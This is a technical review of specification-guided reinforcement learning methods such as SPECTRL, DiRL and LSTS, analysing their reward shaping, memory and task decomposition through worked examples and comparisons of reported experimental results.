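A simplified monitor for "reach q, then p", with no obstacle, shows how the formula works. It has three states, with depths 0, 1 and 2, so D is 2. α is 1 minus the distance to the next goal. If no distance in the environment exceeds 10, α lies between −9 and 1, so C_u can be 9. Successful runs score above 0, so C_l can be 0.

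Suppose one robot gets within 1.2 of q, misses it, and then reaches p. It is still in the initial monitor state, so its shaped reward is −0.2 + 18 × (0 − 2) = −36.2. Another robot reaches q but never gets closer than 8 to p, so its shaped reward is −7 + 18 × (1 − 2) = −25.

| Trajectory | Depth | Highest α | Shaped reward | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| misses q by a little, then reaches p | 0 | −0.2 | −36.2 | −0.2 |
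| reaches q, stays far from p | 1 | −7 | −25 | −7 |
| reaches both, with margin 0.5 | 2 | not used | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The shaped reward scores the robot that completed a subtask higher, while ordinary robustness scores the robot that narrowly missed q higher. So besides adding memory to the TLTL reward, SPECTRL ranks failures first by depth in the monitor, and distance matters mainly between failures at the same depth.

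Most of the partial credit in this example comes from the −36 and −18, which depend only on which monitor transitions have happened. Those transitions depend on whether predicates are true. Only the −0.2 and −7 are graded by distance. An agent could receive the depth credit without any quantitative semantics, which makes it harder to say which part of the shaped reward helps.

### What the ordering theorem guarantees

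Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that if one trajectory has a higher unshaped reward than another, it also has a higher shaped reward. They also prove that if two trajectories end in non-final monitor states of different depths, the one ending in the deeper state has a shaped reward at least as high as the other's.

Both facts follow from the size of the depth term. Two values of α can differ by at most 2C_u, which is the credit for one extra level of depth, so a better distance can never outweigh a completed step. Every non-final state is at least one level short of D, so a failed trajectory scores at most C_u − 2C_u + C_l, which is C_u below the lowest possible reward in a final state.

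The theorem compares individual trajectories. In a deterministic environment, a fixed policy produces one trajectory from a given start, so a ranking of trajectories is also a ranking of policies. Jothimurugan and colleagues limit their claim that shaping preserves the best policy to deterministic environments. In a random environment, the agent maximises its average score, which the large negative scores for early failures can dominate.

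Suppose policy X completes the simplified task in half of its episodes, with margin 0.5. In the other half, it never gets closer to q than 9, which gives a shaped reward of −8 − 36 = −44. Policy Y always reaches q and always stops 1.2 short of p, which gives a shaped reward of −18.2.

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Expected shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | −21.75 |
| Y | 0 | −18.2 |

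Y has a higher shaped reward on average than X, although Y never completes the task. The theorem still holds for every individual comparison, since X's successes score higher than Y's failures and X's failures score lower.

The unshaped reward has a worse problem in random environments. If the reward for failure is literally minus infinity, a policy that fails once in a million episodes has the same expected reward as one that always fails, because any average that includes minus infinity is minus infinity.

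The plain Boolean reward has neither problem. For tasks with a fixed time limit, maximising this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification, as Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) note in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial co-written by all three of SPECTRL's designers. Potential-based shaping, another way to give partial credit, can also preserve the best policy in random environments.

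SPECTRL's experiments used a noisy environment, so the deterministic guarantee did not cover them. The missing guarantee probably made little difference to the final policies. If some policy almost always succeeds, it incurs few of the large penalties, and a policy like Y cannot match its reward. The conflict becomes serious when even the best available policy fails often.

### Seven navigation tasks and a cart-pole

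Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on a simulated robot that moved in two dimensions. The robot's state was its position and remaining fuel, and its actions were velocities of up to 1 in each direction. The simulator added random noise to every movement. The robot started at (5, 0), had 40 steps, and had to avoid a square obstacle spanning 4 to 6 on both axes. A point counted as reached when the robot was within 1 of it on both axes.

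| Task | What the robot had to do, besides avoiding the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 1 | reach (5, 10) |
| 2 | reach (5, 10) without running out of fuel |
| 3 | reach (5, 10), then (5, 0) |
| 4 | reach (5, 10) or (10, 0), then (10, 10) |
| 5 | reach (5, 10), (5, 0), then (10, 0) |
| 6 | as task 5, then (10, 10) |
| 7 | as task 6, then (0, 0) |

The SPECTRL experiments compared four methods. SPECTRL used the shaped reward, and a second version used the unshaped reward. The TLTL baseline used the quantitative value of the specification directly. The fourth method was the constrained cross-entropy method (CCE), which samples many policies, selects those that do best on the objective and the constraints, and samples new policies near them.

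The TLTL baseline and both versions of SPECTRL used augmented random search. This algorithm makes small random changes to the policy's parameters, runs episodes with the changed policies, and moves the parameters in the directions that led to higher total rewards. It learns nothing when all the changes lead to the same total.

Jothimurugan and colleagues measured the satisfaction probability. They ran each method five times per task, dropped the best and the worst run, and plotted the average of the other three.

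SPECTRL came close to 100% in every run on tasks 1 to 5 and in four out of five runs on tasks 6 and 7. The plotted averages leave out the worst run, which removes the one failure on each of those two tasks and makes SPECTRL look more reliable than it was. The same rule can remove a baseline's only success.

TLTL did about as well as SPECTRL on tasks 1, 3 and 4, at least in some runs, although SPECTRL learned faster on tasks 1 and 4. Both TLTL and CCE did poorly on tasks 5, 6 and 7, and CCE's performance had already dropped on task 2, where the fuel limit adds a second constraint. Unshaped SPECTRL had the most trouble on tasks with many steps in sequence, because it could not begin to learn until a random change produced a policy that reached a final monitor state.

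The last experiment used a cart that balances a pole. The cart had to move right to position 0.5 and then return to 0, while keeping the pole within π/15 radians (12 degrees) of vertical. SPECTRL learned this task faster than TLTL, and CCE did not learn it. The learning curves average only three runs.

One reviewer of the paper by Jothimurugan and colleagues asked whether distance-based rewards might trap an agent behind a barrier. The results are somewhat reassuring, because the obstacle lies directly between the start and (5, 10), and SPECTRL still learned to go around it. This may be partly because the shaped reward uses the highest value of α so far, so a detour that temporarily takes the robot further from its goal doesn't lower the reward. But the obstacle is only 2 units wide, and a long wall or a dead end would be a harder test.

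### Memory explains most of the gap with TLTL

SPECTRL and the TLTL baseline used the same specification, predicates, learning algorithm and evaluation measure. Their rewards differed, though both were graded. They also differed in memory, because SPECTRL's policy had a separate small neural network for each monitor state, while the TLTL baseline had a single network that took the environment state as input.

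Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute TLTL's failures on tasks 5 to 7 to its lack of memory. In task 5, the robot passes through the area around (5, 0) twice. It should go to (5, 10) the first time and (10, 0) the second time, so its position alone doesn't determine where it should go next. Fuel falls as the robot moves, so the fuel level roughly indicates how much of the route it has covered, but the policy trained with TLTL evidently did not learn to use this information well enough.

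The tasks on which TLTL kept up fit this explanation. Task 3 also requires a return to the start, but the robot can go up one side of the obstacle and down the other, so it never has to move in two different directions from the same place. In task 4, it can move right to (10, 0) and then straight up. On the cart-pole task, the state includes the cart's velocity, which shows whether the cart is on its way out or back. These three tasks have steps in sequence, but none of them requires much memory.

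The original TLTL experiments support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues succeeded with a sequence of three goals, using a policy with separate parameters for each time step. The baseline in the SPECTRL experiments used the same reward, but its policy did not depend on the time step. The baseline's failures therefore do not show that robustness is a bad reward for sequences.

Eappen and Jagannathan (2022) ran a cleaner test of memory in *DistSPECTRL*, which extends SPECTRL to teams of agents. They trained some teams with the usual access to the monitor state and others without it, and gave both the same shaped reward. In the table, all agents must be at a shared goal at the same time, while each agent can reach an individual goal in its own time.

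| Task | Satisfied with monitor state | Satisfied without it |
|---|---|---|
| two shared goals in a plane | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| three shared goals in a plane | 99.1% | 0% |
| one individual goal, then two shared goals | 97.6% | 94.8% |
| a choice of individual goals, then the previous task | 97.3% | 0% |
| one individual and two shared goals in 3D space | 98.5% | 0% |
| repeated retreat and attack in the game StarCraft II | 86.8% | 0% |

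On four of the six tasks, removing the monitor state from the policy's input reduced a high success rate to zero. The reward was the same in both cases, so its grading cannot explain the difference. The policy's memory alone can produce a gap at least as large as the one between SPECTRL and TLTL.

The two exceptions show that it is hard to predict when memory will matter. In both the task with three shared goals and the task with one individual and two shared goals, the agents go to (5, 0), back to (0, 0) and then to (3, 0), so they have to retrace part of their path. Yet teams without the monitor state failed completely on one task and almost always succeeded on the other. These experiments also used several agents and a different learning algorithm, so the percentages do not transfer directly to SPECTRL's single robot.

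The obvious next experiment would have been to give TLTL the monitor state. Another reviewer of the paper by Jothimurugan and colleagues suspected that adding some history to TLTL's state would be a small modification. If both methods had the same memory and the same network for each monitor state, the remaining gap between them would have measured how much SPECTRL's shaped reward improves on ordinary robustness. That result would have been useful, but the experiment would still have compared two graded rewards.

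### The missing Boolean reward

The comparison between the shaped and unshaped versions of SPECTRL is better controlled, because both use the same monitor, policy and learning algorithm. It shows that partial credit for failures made a large difference on the longer tasks. The unshaped version gives no credit for incomplete attempts, but it still gives a higher reward for a success with a wide margin than for one with a narrow margin, so it is not a Boolean baseline.

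Jothimurugan and colleagues do describe the plain Boolean reward, but they did not train an agent on it.

| Reward | Policy sees the monitor state | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRL, shaped | yes | graded, with depth first | graded |
| SPECTRL, unshaped | yes | all minus infinity | graded |
| TLTL | no | graded | graded |
| Boolean reward, not run | not applicable | all 0 | all 1 |

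Judging from the unshaped results, the Boolean reward would probably also have stalled on tasks 5 to 7, because both rewards are constant until the agent first succeeds and so give augmented random search nothing to follow. On shorter tasks, where random policies sometimes succeed, the Boolean reward might have done better than the unshaped one. Raising a policy's success rate from 50% to 60% raises its expected Boolean reward from 0.5 to 0.6, but its expected unshaped reward stays at minus infinity because failures score minus infinity.

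Even if the Boolean reward had failed on every long task, SPECTRL's success would not necessarily be due to grading. The shaped reward also rewards depth in the monitor, and that part is Boolean, as the worked example showed. To separate the two effects, Jothimurugan and colleagues would have needed to train another agent with the same monitor and the depth reward but no α. The gap between that agent and one trained on the plain Boolean reward would measure the effect of rewarding completed steps. The gap between that agent and shaped SPECTRL would measure the effect of grading, provided that both received the same reward for successes.

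It is unclear how much difference grading would make. On all the tasks except task 4, the first goal is 10 units from the start, and a robot that has never come near it gets no depth credit, so distance would be its only guide. Once the robot can reach the first goal, depth credit rewards it for continuing to do so, but it must still find the next goal without help unless the reward measures distance. Depth credit alone might therefore work well when goals are close together or easy to reach by chance, and badly when they are far apart.

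The tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues treats sparse rewards and the need for memory as separate obstacles. It lists reward shaping and quantitative semantics as remedies for sparse rewards, and automata or reward machines as remedies for missing memory. SPECTRL applied both kinds of remedy at once, which was sensible but makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to its gains over TLTL and CCE. Seven years after SPECTRL was first published, Bozkurt and colleagues compared graded and discretised versions of one reward machine with the same memory. The two versions had similar satisfaction rates, though the graded one usually reached higher robustness.

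## What did the DiRL experiments compare?

SPECTRL learned its two longest navigation tasks in only four runs out of five. In *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tried longer tasks with DiRL, which keeps SPECTRL's specification language but splits each task into subtasks and trains a separate policy for each. DiRL did far better than its competitors on long tasks. Its policies learned from graded rewards, but so did every other method in the experiments that learned from a specification, so graded rewards cannot explain its lead.

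### From a formula to a graph of subtasks

DiRL first turns the specification into a graph. Each vertex represents a region of the state space, such as all positions within distance 1 of a goal, and the first vertex represents the starting states. Each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to the next while meeting any safety condition attached to that edge.

The four SPECTRL constructs determine the shape of the graph. "Achieve b" produces a single edge from the start to the region where b is true. "φ ensuring b" keeps the graph of φ and adds b as a safety condition on every edge. "φ₁; φ₂" connects the end of one graph to the beginning of the other, and "φ₁ or φ₂" merges their starting vertices so the agent can take either branch. A trajectory satisfies the specification exactly when it follows some path from the start to a final vertex. The graph has at most one more vertex than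 the specification has operators.

Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate this with a three-by-three grid of rooms. A robot starts in the bottom-left room and must visit the top-left or bottom-right room, then the top-right room, while avoiding an obstacle. The graph has four vertices and four edges. DiRL builds it from the formula alone, so it includes an edge from the bottom-right room to the top-right one, although walls block the direct way between them. DiRL can detect this blockage only by trying to train a policy for that edge.

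### Deciding which subtasks to train

The success probability P of an edge is the chance that its policy safely reaches the next region. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the chance of completing the path. Shortest-path algorithms add edge weights, so DiRL gives each edge the weight −log P. An edge whose policy always succeeds has weight 0, and the path with the lowest total weight has the highest chance of being completed.

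DiRL then runs a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, and trains a policy only when the search needs the cost of its edge:

1. Take the unprocessed vertex with the cheapest known path from the start.
2. If it is a final vertex, stop and return the policies along that path.
3. Otherwise, run those policies to find out in which states the robot arrives at the vertex.
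4. Train a policy for each outgoing edge from those arrival states, and estimate its success probability from test runs.

Suppose training in the nine rooms would give the following results.

| Edge | Success probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| start to top-left | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| start to bottom-right | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| top-left to top-right | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| bottom-right to top-right | 0.10 | 2.30 |

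DiRL trains the two edges that leave the start. The bottom-right room has the lower cost, so DiRL processes it first and finds a path through it to the top-right room with a total cost of 2.35. The top-left room has a cost of 0.22, so DiRL processes it next and finds a path through it to the top-right room with a total cost of 0.33. The top-right room is now the unprocessed vertex with the lowest cost, and the search ends. The chosen path, through the top-left room, succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, compared with 0.095 for the path through the bottom-right room. An agent that always took the easier next subtask would have gone to the bottom-right room.

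The search can also reduce training. If the last edge in the table had succeeded 90% of the time, the path through the bottom-right room would have had a cost of 0.16 and a success rate of 85.5%. DiRL would have stopped there without training the edge from top-left to top-right. Training that edge could not have produced a better path, because no path through the top-left room can succeed more than 80% of the time.

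Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the policies along a path with k edges satisfy

satisfaction probability ≥ exp(−total cost) = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ

The true probability can be higher than this bound because the robot may happen to satisfy the specification along another path. DiRL therefore looks for the path with the best lower bound on the satisfaction probability. A plain Boolean reward measures the satisfaction probability itself.

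DiRL may not find the best path, because Dijkstra's algorithm assumes fixed edge weights, whereas the weight of a DiRL edge depends on where in the region the robot starts. Suppose one route reaches a room 90% of the time and ends beside a wall, while another reaches it 80% of the time and ends beside the next door. If the next subtask succeeds 50% of the time from the wall and 95% of the time from the door, the first route completes both subtasks 45% of the time and the second 76%. DiRL still keeps the first route, because it reaches the room more reliably, and trains the next policy only from beside the wall.

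*Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (Xu and Fekri, 2024) describes a related weakness of methods that train a separate skill for each subgoal. In its example, a robot must visit a red ball and then a blue one, and needs a key from its first room to open a locked door on the way. A policy trained only to reach the red ball is not rewarded for picking up the key, so the robot has to go back for it later. DiRL's edge policies have the same limitation, since each learns only its own subtask.

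### A Boolean objective with graded training

DiRL uses both kinds of signal. The objective for an edge is Boolean, with a reward of 1 if the trajectory achieves the edge and 0 otherwise, and the edge costs depend only on this success rate. But in the experiments, Jothimurugan and colleagues trained the edge policies on a quantitative reward at every step:

R_step = R_reach + R_safe

R_reach = the value of b in the new state

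R_safe = min(0, the value of c in the new state)

Here b is the predicate that defines the target region and c is the safety condition. SPECTRL's distance function is 1 minus the distance to the target, so with it R_reach is positive only within distance 1 of the target. R_safe is 0 while the robot is safe and can only lower the reward.

When an edge joins two subtasks with different safety conditions, c and then c′, the safety term R_safe follows an additional rule. As long as c has held on every step, R_safe uses the larger of the values for c and c′, so the robot may switch from one condition to the other. Once c has failed, R_safe uses only the value for c′.

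Summing these rewards over an episode favours policies that spend many steps close to the target. The same kind of sum favoured the robot stuck at the wall over the one that walked around it. Such a sum can also favour an unsafe shortcut. In the next table, two robots take four steps each, and the second robot cuts through an obstacle on its second step, reaching a depth of 0.3.

| Route | Distance to target after each step | Safety penalty | Sum of rewards | Edge achieved? |
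|---|---|---|---|---|
| around the obstacle | 3, 3, 2, 0.5 | 0 | −4.5 | yes |
| through the obstacle | 3, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.3 | −1.8 | no |

The shortcut scores higher because getting close to the target early adds more to the score than the penalty subtracts. If the designer measured clearance as SPECTRL did, with a value of 0 anywhere inside the obstacle, there would be no penalty.

The Boolean success rate helps the search avoid a policy that takes the shortcut. Such a policy has a low success probability, so its edge has a high cost, and the search will use another path if a better one exists. But the search cannot improve the policy, and if every path includes that edge, DiRL will return a policy that usually fails.

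Krsmanović and Finkbeiner also derive a graph of subtasks from a specification, but they train a single policy on one subtask after another, using the robustness it achieves both as the training signal and to decide when it moves to the next subtask.

### Nine rooms, sixteen rooms and a robot arm

Jothimurugan and colleagues compared DiRL with SPECTRL, TLTL, the reward machine methods QRM and HRM, and R-AVI, which combines planning over subgoal regions with learned policies. They gave R-AVI the graph and regions that DiRL had built, and ran it only on the tasks it supports. For QRM and HRM, they also tried variants that reuse each experience for other states of the reward machine.

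In both room environments, the robot chose a speed and a direction at each step. The nine-room environment had five tasks. DiRL trained its edge policies with augmented random search, the algorithm used for SPECTRL. All results are averages over ten runs.

| Task | What the robot had to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | reach the top-left room, then return to the start |
| 2 | reach the top-left or the bottom-right room |
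| 3 | as task 2, then reach the top-right room |
| 4 | reach the top-left room while avoiding the obstacle |
| 5 | as task 4 or reach the bottom-right room, then reach the top-right room |

Most methods did reasonably well on tasks 2 and 4. None of the baselines learned task 5, and only R-AVI learned task 3.

Task 3 adds one room to task 2. The robot can complete task 2 by choosing either the top-left or the bottom-right room, but in task 3 it has to choose the top-left room, because walls block the direct way from the bottom-right room to the final one. R-AVI is the only baseline that plans over subgoals, so its success suggests that the others needed planning. Its learning curves somewhat overstate its success, because they show how often the robot reached the final region, which can be more often than it satisfied the whole specification.

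The sixteen-room tasks consisted of repeated segments. In each segment, the robot had to avoid obstacles and reach the diagonally opposite room of a rectangle through either of the other two corner rooms. The graphs for these tasks have the following sizes.

| Task | Segments | Edges in the graph | Possible routes | Subtasks on each route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
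| 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 8 |

DiRL learned good policies for all five tasks when all the doors were open, while no baseline got beyond task 2. It also did so when Jothimurugan and colleagues blocked some of the doors, which left fewer policies that satisfied the specification.

The number of samples DiRL needed for a given success probability grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges, even though the number of routes doubles with each additional segment. This is partly by design, because DiRL trains each edge at most once and gives every edge the same number of episodes. But the experiment also showed that the number of episodes per edge did not have to rise much on longer tasks, although longer routes need more reliable policies. To succeed 90% of the time overall, a route with two subtasks needs a success rate of about 95% on each, and a route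 with eight needs about 98.7%. The similar layout of the rooms probably helped, since one very difficult edge could have dominated the total.

The third environment was a simulated Fetch robot arm with a block on a table. The basic specification was to move the gripper near the block, hold the block, lift it and bring it to a goal, which was random in one version and fixed in another. In the hardest version, the arm had to lift the block and then visit two goals in order, with a choice between two pairs of goals. DiRL learned all three tasks, although the hardest took longer, and the baselines were ineffective. The results are averages over five runs.

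The comparison with TLTL on the arm is also confounded by the learning algorithm, because DiRL used TD3, which learns from individual steps stored in memory, and the TLTL baseline used augmented random search. The room experiments do not have this confound, because both methods used augmented random search.

### Decomposition and planning explain more than grading

Reward machines could have supplied the missing Boolean comparison. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that reward machines generated from temporal formulas give sparse rewards. For the QRM and HRM baselines, they instead wrote the machines by hand and gave them continuous rewards. This probably helped the baselines, but it meant that no agent learned from acceptance alone.

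| Method | Reward | Memory of progress | Plans over subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiRL | graded, at every step | yes | yes |
| SPECTRL | graded, at the end | yes | no |
| TLTL | graded, at the end | no | no |
| QRM and HRM | continuous, written by hand | yes | no |

SPECTRL is the most useful baseline because it had the same specification language as DiRL, along with a graded reward and a memory of completed subtasks. It still failed on tasks with more than one segment, so a graded reward and memory were not enough on these tasks, at least in SPECTRL's form. Jothimurugan and colleagues say it failed because it does not split the learning problem into simpler ones and does not plan.

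It is harder to say how much each of these contributed. HRM also learns policies for subtasks, but it learns by trial and error which subtask to attempt. Its failure is some evidence that planning matters, though its rewards and learning algorithm also differed from DiRL's. R-AVI has both subtask policies and planning, and Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute its poor scaling to retraining every policy several times as the starting states change.

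DiRL also had an advantage unrelated to its reward or planning, because it assumes that training can restart from any state the robot has already visited. To practise the eighth subtask, DiRL can place the robot where that subtask begins, while a baseline's robot has to complete the first seven in the same episode. Jothimurugan and colleagues gave the baselines longer episodes, with more than enough steps for the longest path. This gives the robot time to reach the later subtasks but does not make it more likely to reach them.

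Restarts also affect the sample counts. If every subtask takes the same number of steps, practising each of eight subtasks once takes 8 units of experience with restarts. Without them, the robot has to repeat the earlier subtasks each time, which takes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 units, and the total grows with the square of the path length. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest repeating the earlier subtasks when restarts are impossible, as with a physical robot. DiRL would still work there, but the number of samples it needs might no longer grow roughly linearly with path length.

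A direct test of grading would train DiRL's edge policies once with the graded step rewards and once with the Boolean reward, keeping the graph, search and restarts the same. Jothimurugan and colleagues define both rewards but report results only for the graded one. As with SPECTRL's depth credit, the Boolean version would probably work better over short distances than long ones.

### Later systems tested against DiRL

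Shukla, Wright and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on this question in *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their system, LSTS, uses the same kind of graph as DiRL but divides training time differently. DiRL spends a fixed number of episodes on each edge it trains. LSTS trains one edge for a short time, updates a running average of that edge's returns, and usually continues with the edge with the highest average. Once it has a reliable path to a vertex, it drops any unfinished edges that lead only to that vertex.

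LSTS rewards a policy only for completing its subtask. In the grid experiment, a policy that finished after n of its 100 allowed interactions received 1 − 0.9 × n/100, so finishing after 20 interactions gave a reward of 0.82. A policy that failed received 0, however close it came to finishing.

The task was to pick up either of two keys, open a door and reach a goal without touching lava. Shukla and colleagues ran ten trials and used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for all methods.

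| Method | Interactions, in millions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTS, continuing to the next subtask within an episode | 2.45 | 95% |
| LSTS | 2.72 | 96% |
| DiRL, stopping each subtask once learned | 4.06 | 95% |
| DiRL | 5.47 | 94% |
| QRM | 50 | 5% |
| learning the whole task from scratch | 50 | 0% |

LSTS needed about half as many interactions as DiRL. Roughly half of the saving came from ending training on a subtask once the policy had learned it, since the modified version of DiRL saved that much without a new way of choosing edges. Shukla and colleagues describe the reduction as "orders of magnitude", which fits the comparison with methods that never learned the task but not the comparison with DiRL.

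LSTS's subtask policies reached a 96% success rate without quantitative semantics. This result matters more for the question of grading, because it shows that splitting up a task can make success-only rewards workable. LSTS also did not need DiRL's restarts, because the agent used its learned policies to reach the start of each new subtask. However, the grid was small, and an agent exploring it at random has a fair chance of finding a key.

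Shukla and colleagues also used success-only rewards in two robot simulations, with ten trials each. In one, a wheeled robot with a camera had to collect a key and reach a goal while avoiding lava. LSTS reached the target success rate with 2 million fewer interactions than the modified DiRL. In the other, an arm had to push two objects into place, and LSTS needed 500,000 fewer interactions. To help with the sparse reward, the arm's training used hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever goal it reached.

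In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) kept DiRL's search and changed the specification. Their system, AutoSpec, looks for edges on which the policy often fails and makes their subtasks more precise, for example by adding a waypoint or removing part of a target region. They prove that any trajectory satisfying the new specification also satisfies the old one. In a nine-room task where one room of the goal region was a trap, removing the trap from the region raised the success rate from 15% to 85%.

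Ambadkar and colleagues also generated five 100-room environments with random doors and goals. DiRL succeeded about 20% of the time alone and about 60% with AutoSpec, although their appendix puts the second figure at about 50%. These figures are products of the success rates along the best path, so they correspond to DiRL's lower bound. With AutoSpec, DiRL trained four to seven more edges per environment and took 390 seconds on average instead of about 240. Ambadkar and colleagues describe the rewards as dense both with and without refinement, so the improvement came from the structure of the task.

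On another 100-room task, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from nearly 0% to about 60% but could not help LSTS. LSTS spread its training over too many edges, so several stayed at 0% success and AutoSpec had no successful trajectories to learn from. LSTS's way of choosing edges, which saved about a third of the interactions on a small grid, may therefore work poorly on much larger ones.

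## What happens when Boolean and quantitative monitors are tested side by side?

None of the DiRL experiments trained the same agent once on a graded reward and once on a Boolean one. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) made this comparison in 12 environments. The paper concludes that the quantitative reward consistently matches or beats the Boolean one. In one environment it led by 90 percentage points. But in most environments the two rewards differed in more than grading, or did not differ in grading at all. In the cleanest comparison, on a cart-pole, the gap was 2.4 points.

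### How each monitor computes a reward

Adalat and Belardinelli call the program that computes the reward a "monitor". After every step, the monitor reads the new state and outputs a number. The designer supplies a list of weighted formulas, and the monitor adds up their contributions.

A Boolean monitor translates each LTLf formula into an automaton. A formula contributes its full weight on every step that leaves its automaton in an accepting state, and nothing on other steps.

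A quantitative monitor gives each formula a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the formula's weight. For each atomic predicate, the designer writes a function that returns a value from 0 to 1. The score of "not A" is 1 minus the score of A, and the other operators follow the same minimum and maximum rules as robustness. The quantitative monitor grades the whole formula, unlike numeric reward machines, which add distances to an otherwise Boolean machine.

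This scale has no threshold between success and failure, whereas robustness has one at zero. A cart halfway to its goal scores 0.5 for "at the goal", although the Boolean version of the predicate is false there.

The quantitative monitor stores running maxima and minima in registers. Suppose the formula is "eventually at the goal", with weight 10.

| Step | Score for "at the goal" | Boolean reward | Quantitative reward |
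|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The quantitative reward stays at 6 on step 3 because "eventually" keeps the best score so far. "Always" keeps the worst score so far, so if a pole wobbles once and its balance score drops to 0.5, "always balanced" contributes at most half its weight for the rest of the episode, even if the pole steadies. On a finite trajectory, "eventually always A" is true exactly when A holds on the last step, so the monitor uses the current score of A instead of a running value.

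Both monitors also output a fixed value, zero or negative, for the rest of the episode once the agent violates a safety formula, whatever the other formulas would have contributed. The software classes a formula as a safety formula if it contains no "until", and therefore no "eventually". Adalat and Belardinelli give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light and should not be able to make up for it later. Under the quantitative monitor, a formula counts as violated only when the score falls to 0.

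The quantitative monitor's number of states grows only linearly with the length of the formula, because the monitor moves through a fixed chain of states regardless of what the agent does and keeps everything that depends on the trajectory in registers. However, the published definition adds only the monitor's state to the policy's input. The agent therefore can't determine from that state which parts of the task it has completed, as it can with a Boolean monitor. SPECTRL avoided this problem by giving the policy both the state and the registers.

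Adalat and Belardinelli present a theorem that a policy needs no memory beyond the environment state and the monitor state. The theorem fails for rewards that depend on a register. With the formula in the table, an agent at a given position may receive a reward of 2 or 6, depending on how close it came earlier, and nothing in its input distinguishes the two cases. This probably had little effect on the results, since most of the 12 tasks have one goal and the agent can see whether it has reached that goal.

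The register rules also get the order of events wrong. The paper's worked example requires an event a, with an event b at the same time or later. The printed rule takes the minimum of the current value of a and the best value of b so far. If a happens on step 1 and b on step 2, the formula is true, but this minimum is 0 on both steps. The rule would give credit for b followed by a instead. This does not affect the results, because none of the 12 specifications requires two events in a fixed order. However, the monitor as printed could not handle a task like "reach q, then p".

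### Twelve environments and one hidden score

Six of the environments are simulated physics problems with continuous states. Adalat and Belardinelli trained agents on these with PPO, in ten runs of 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps. The other six are small grids, where they used Q-learning with a table of values, in 500 runs of 2,000 episodes. In every environment they also trained a third agent on a hand-written reward, usually the one that came with the environment.

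They judged all the agents by a task-completion score from 0% to 100%, based on how each episode ended. The agents never received this score. The table gives its average over all training episodes.

| Environment | Task | Original reward | Boolean | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | swing the tip of a two-link arm up to a target height | 99.07% | 4.84% | 94.77% |
| Cart-pole | balance a pole on a cart and move the cart to a goal | 44.67% | 30.92% | 33.34% |
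| Mountain Car | rock an underpowered car up a hill | 39.82% | 37.04% | 42.28% |
| Pendulum | swing a pendulum upright and hold it there | 74.39% | 45.03% | 72.11% |
| Bipedal Walker | walk without falling over | 16.78% | 7.43% | 14.43% |
| Lunar Lander | land gently on a pad | 57.45% | 43.44% | 45.61% |
| Frozen Lake | cross a grid without falling into a hole | 58.86% | 62.16% | 58.96% |
| Cliff Walking | cross a grid without stepping off a cliff | 85.33% | 84.38% | 84.95% |
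| Taxi | pick up a passenger and drive to a destination | 71.19% | 46.50% | 52.76% |
| Island Navigation | reach a goal without entering the water | 96.81% | 76.37% | 76.72% |
| Conveyor Belt | push a vase off a moving belt before it breaks | 60.96% | 27.10% | 28.70% |
| Sokoban | get past a box without trapping it | 50.23% | 52.00% | 53.15% |

The quantitative agent scored higher than the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments. The agent with the hand-written reward scored higher than the quantitative one in nine.

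Using one hidden score for all three agents was a good decision, since their rewards are on different scales. But an average over training mixes the speed of learning with the quality of the final policy. On the PPO tasks it also gives extra weight to agents that finish quickly, because Adalat and Belardinelli fixed the number of steps, not episodes. For example, an Acrobot agent might fail for its first 100,000 steps, at 500 steps per episode, and then succeed in 100 steps every time. After 500,000 steps it would have 200 failures and 4,000 successes, an average success rate of 95%, even though it failed for a fifth of its training steps.

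The score also gives partial credit, often using the same functions as the quantitative monitor. It is the mean of the position and balance scores for the cart-pole, the position score for Mountain Car, and a combination of the formula's two predicates for the pendulum and the walker. The quantitative agent therefore trains on much of what the test measures, as the robustness agents did in Li and colleagues' experiments. Adalat and Belardinelli do not report how often any agent satisfied its specification.

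They also report how long each agent's rewards took to stop changing, and claim that quantitative monitors shorten this time. The quantitative agent's rewards settled earlier on three of the six grids (Frozen Lake, Cliff Walking and Taxi) and later on the other three.

Convergence is also poor evidence of learning. With the 100-episode window listed for PPO, the convergence test cannot succeed before episode 600, and the Boolean agents on Acrobot, Mountain Car and Pendulum all passed it at exactly 600. Their rewards had probably been flat from the start. The grid figures are harder to interpret because the 32-episode window described for those tasks makes episode 192 the earliest possible result, yet the reported average for the quantitative agent on Cliff Walking is 2.3.

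### What differed besides the grading

The paper's appendix lists the specifications for every environment, so readers can check what changed between the Boolean and quantitative agents.

| Environment | Difference in formulas or weights | Predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | none | Boolean or graded |
| Pendulum | none | exact equality or graded |
| Bipedal Walker | none | a score of at least 0.99, or graded |
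| Acrobot | quantitative version adds speed and raises the goal's weight from 10 to 50 | Boolean or graded |
| Mountain Car | quantitative version adds speed | Boolean or graded |
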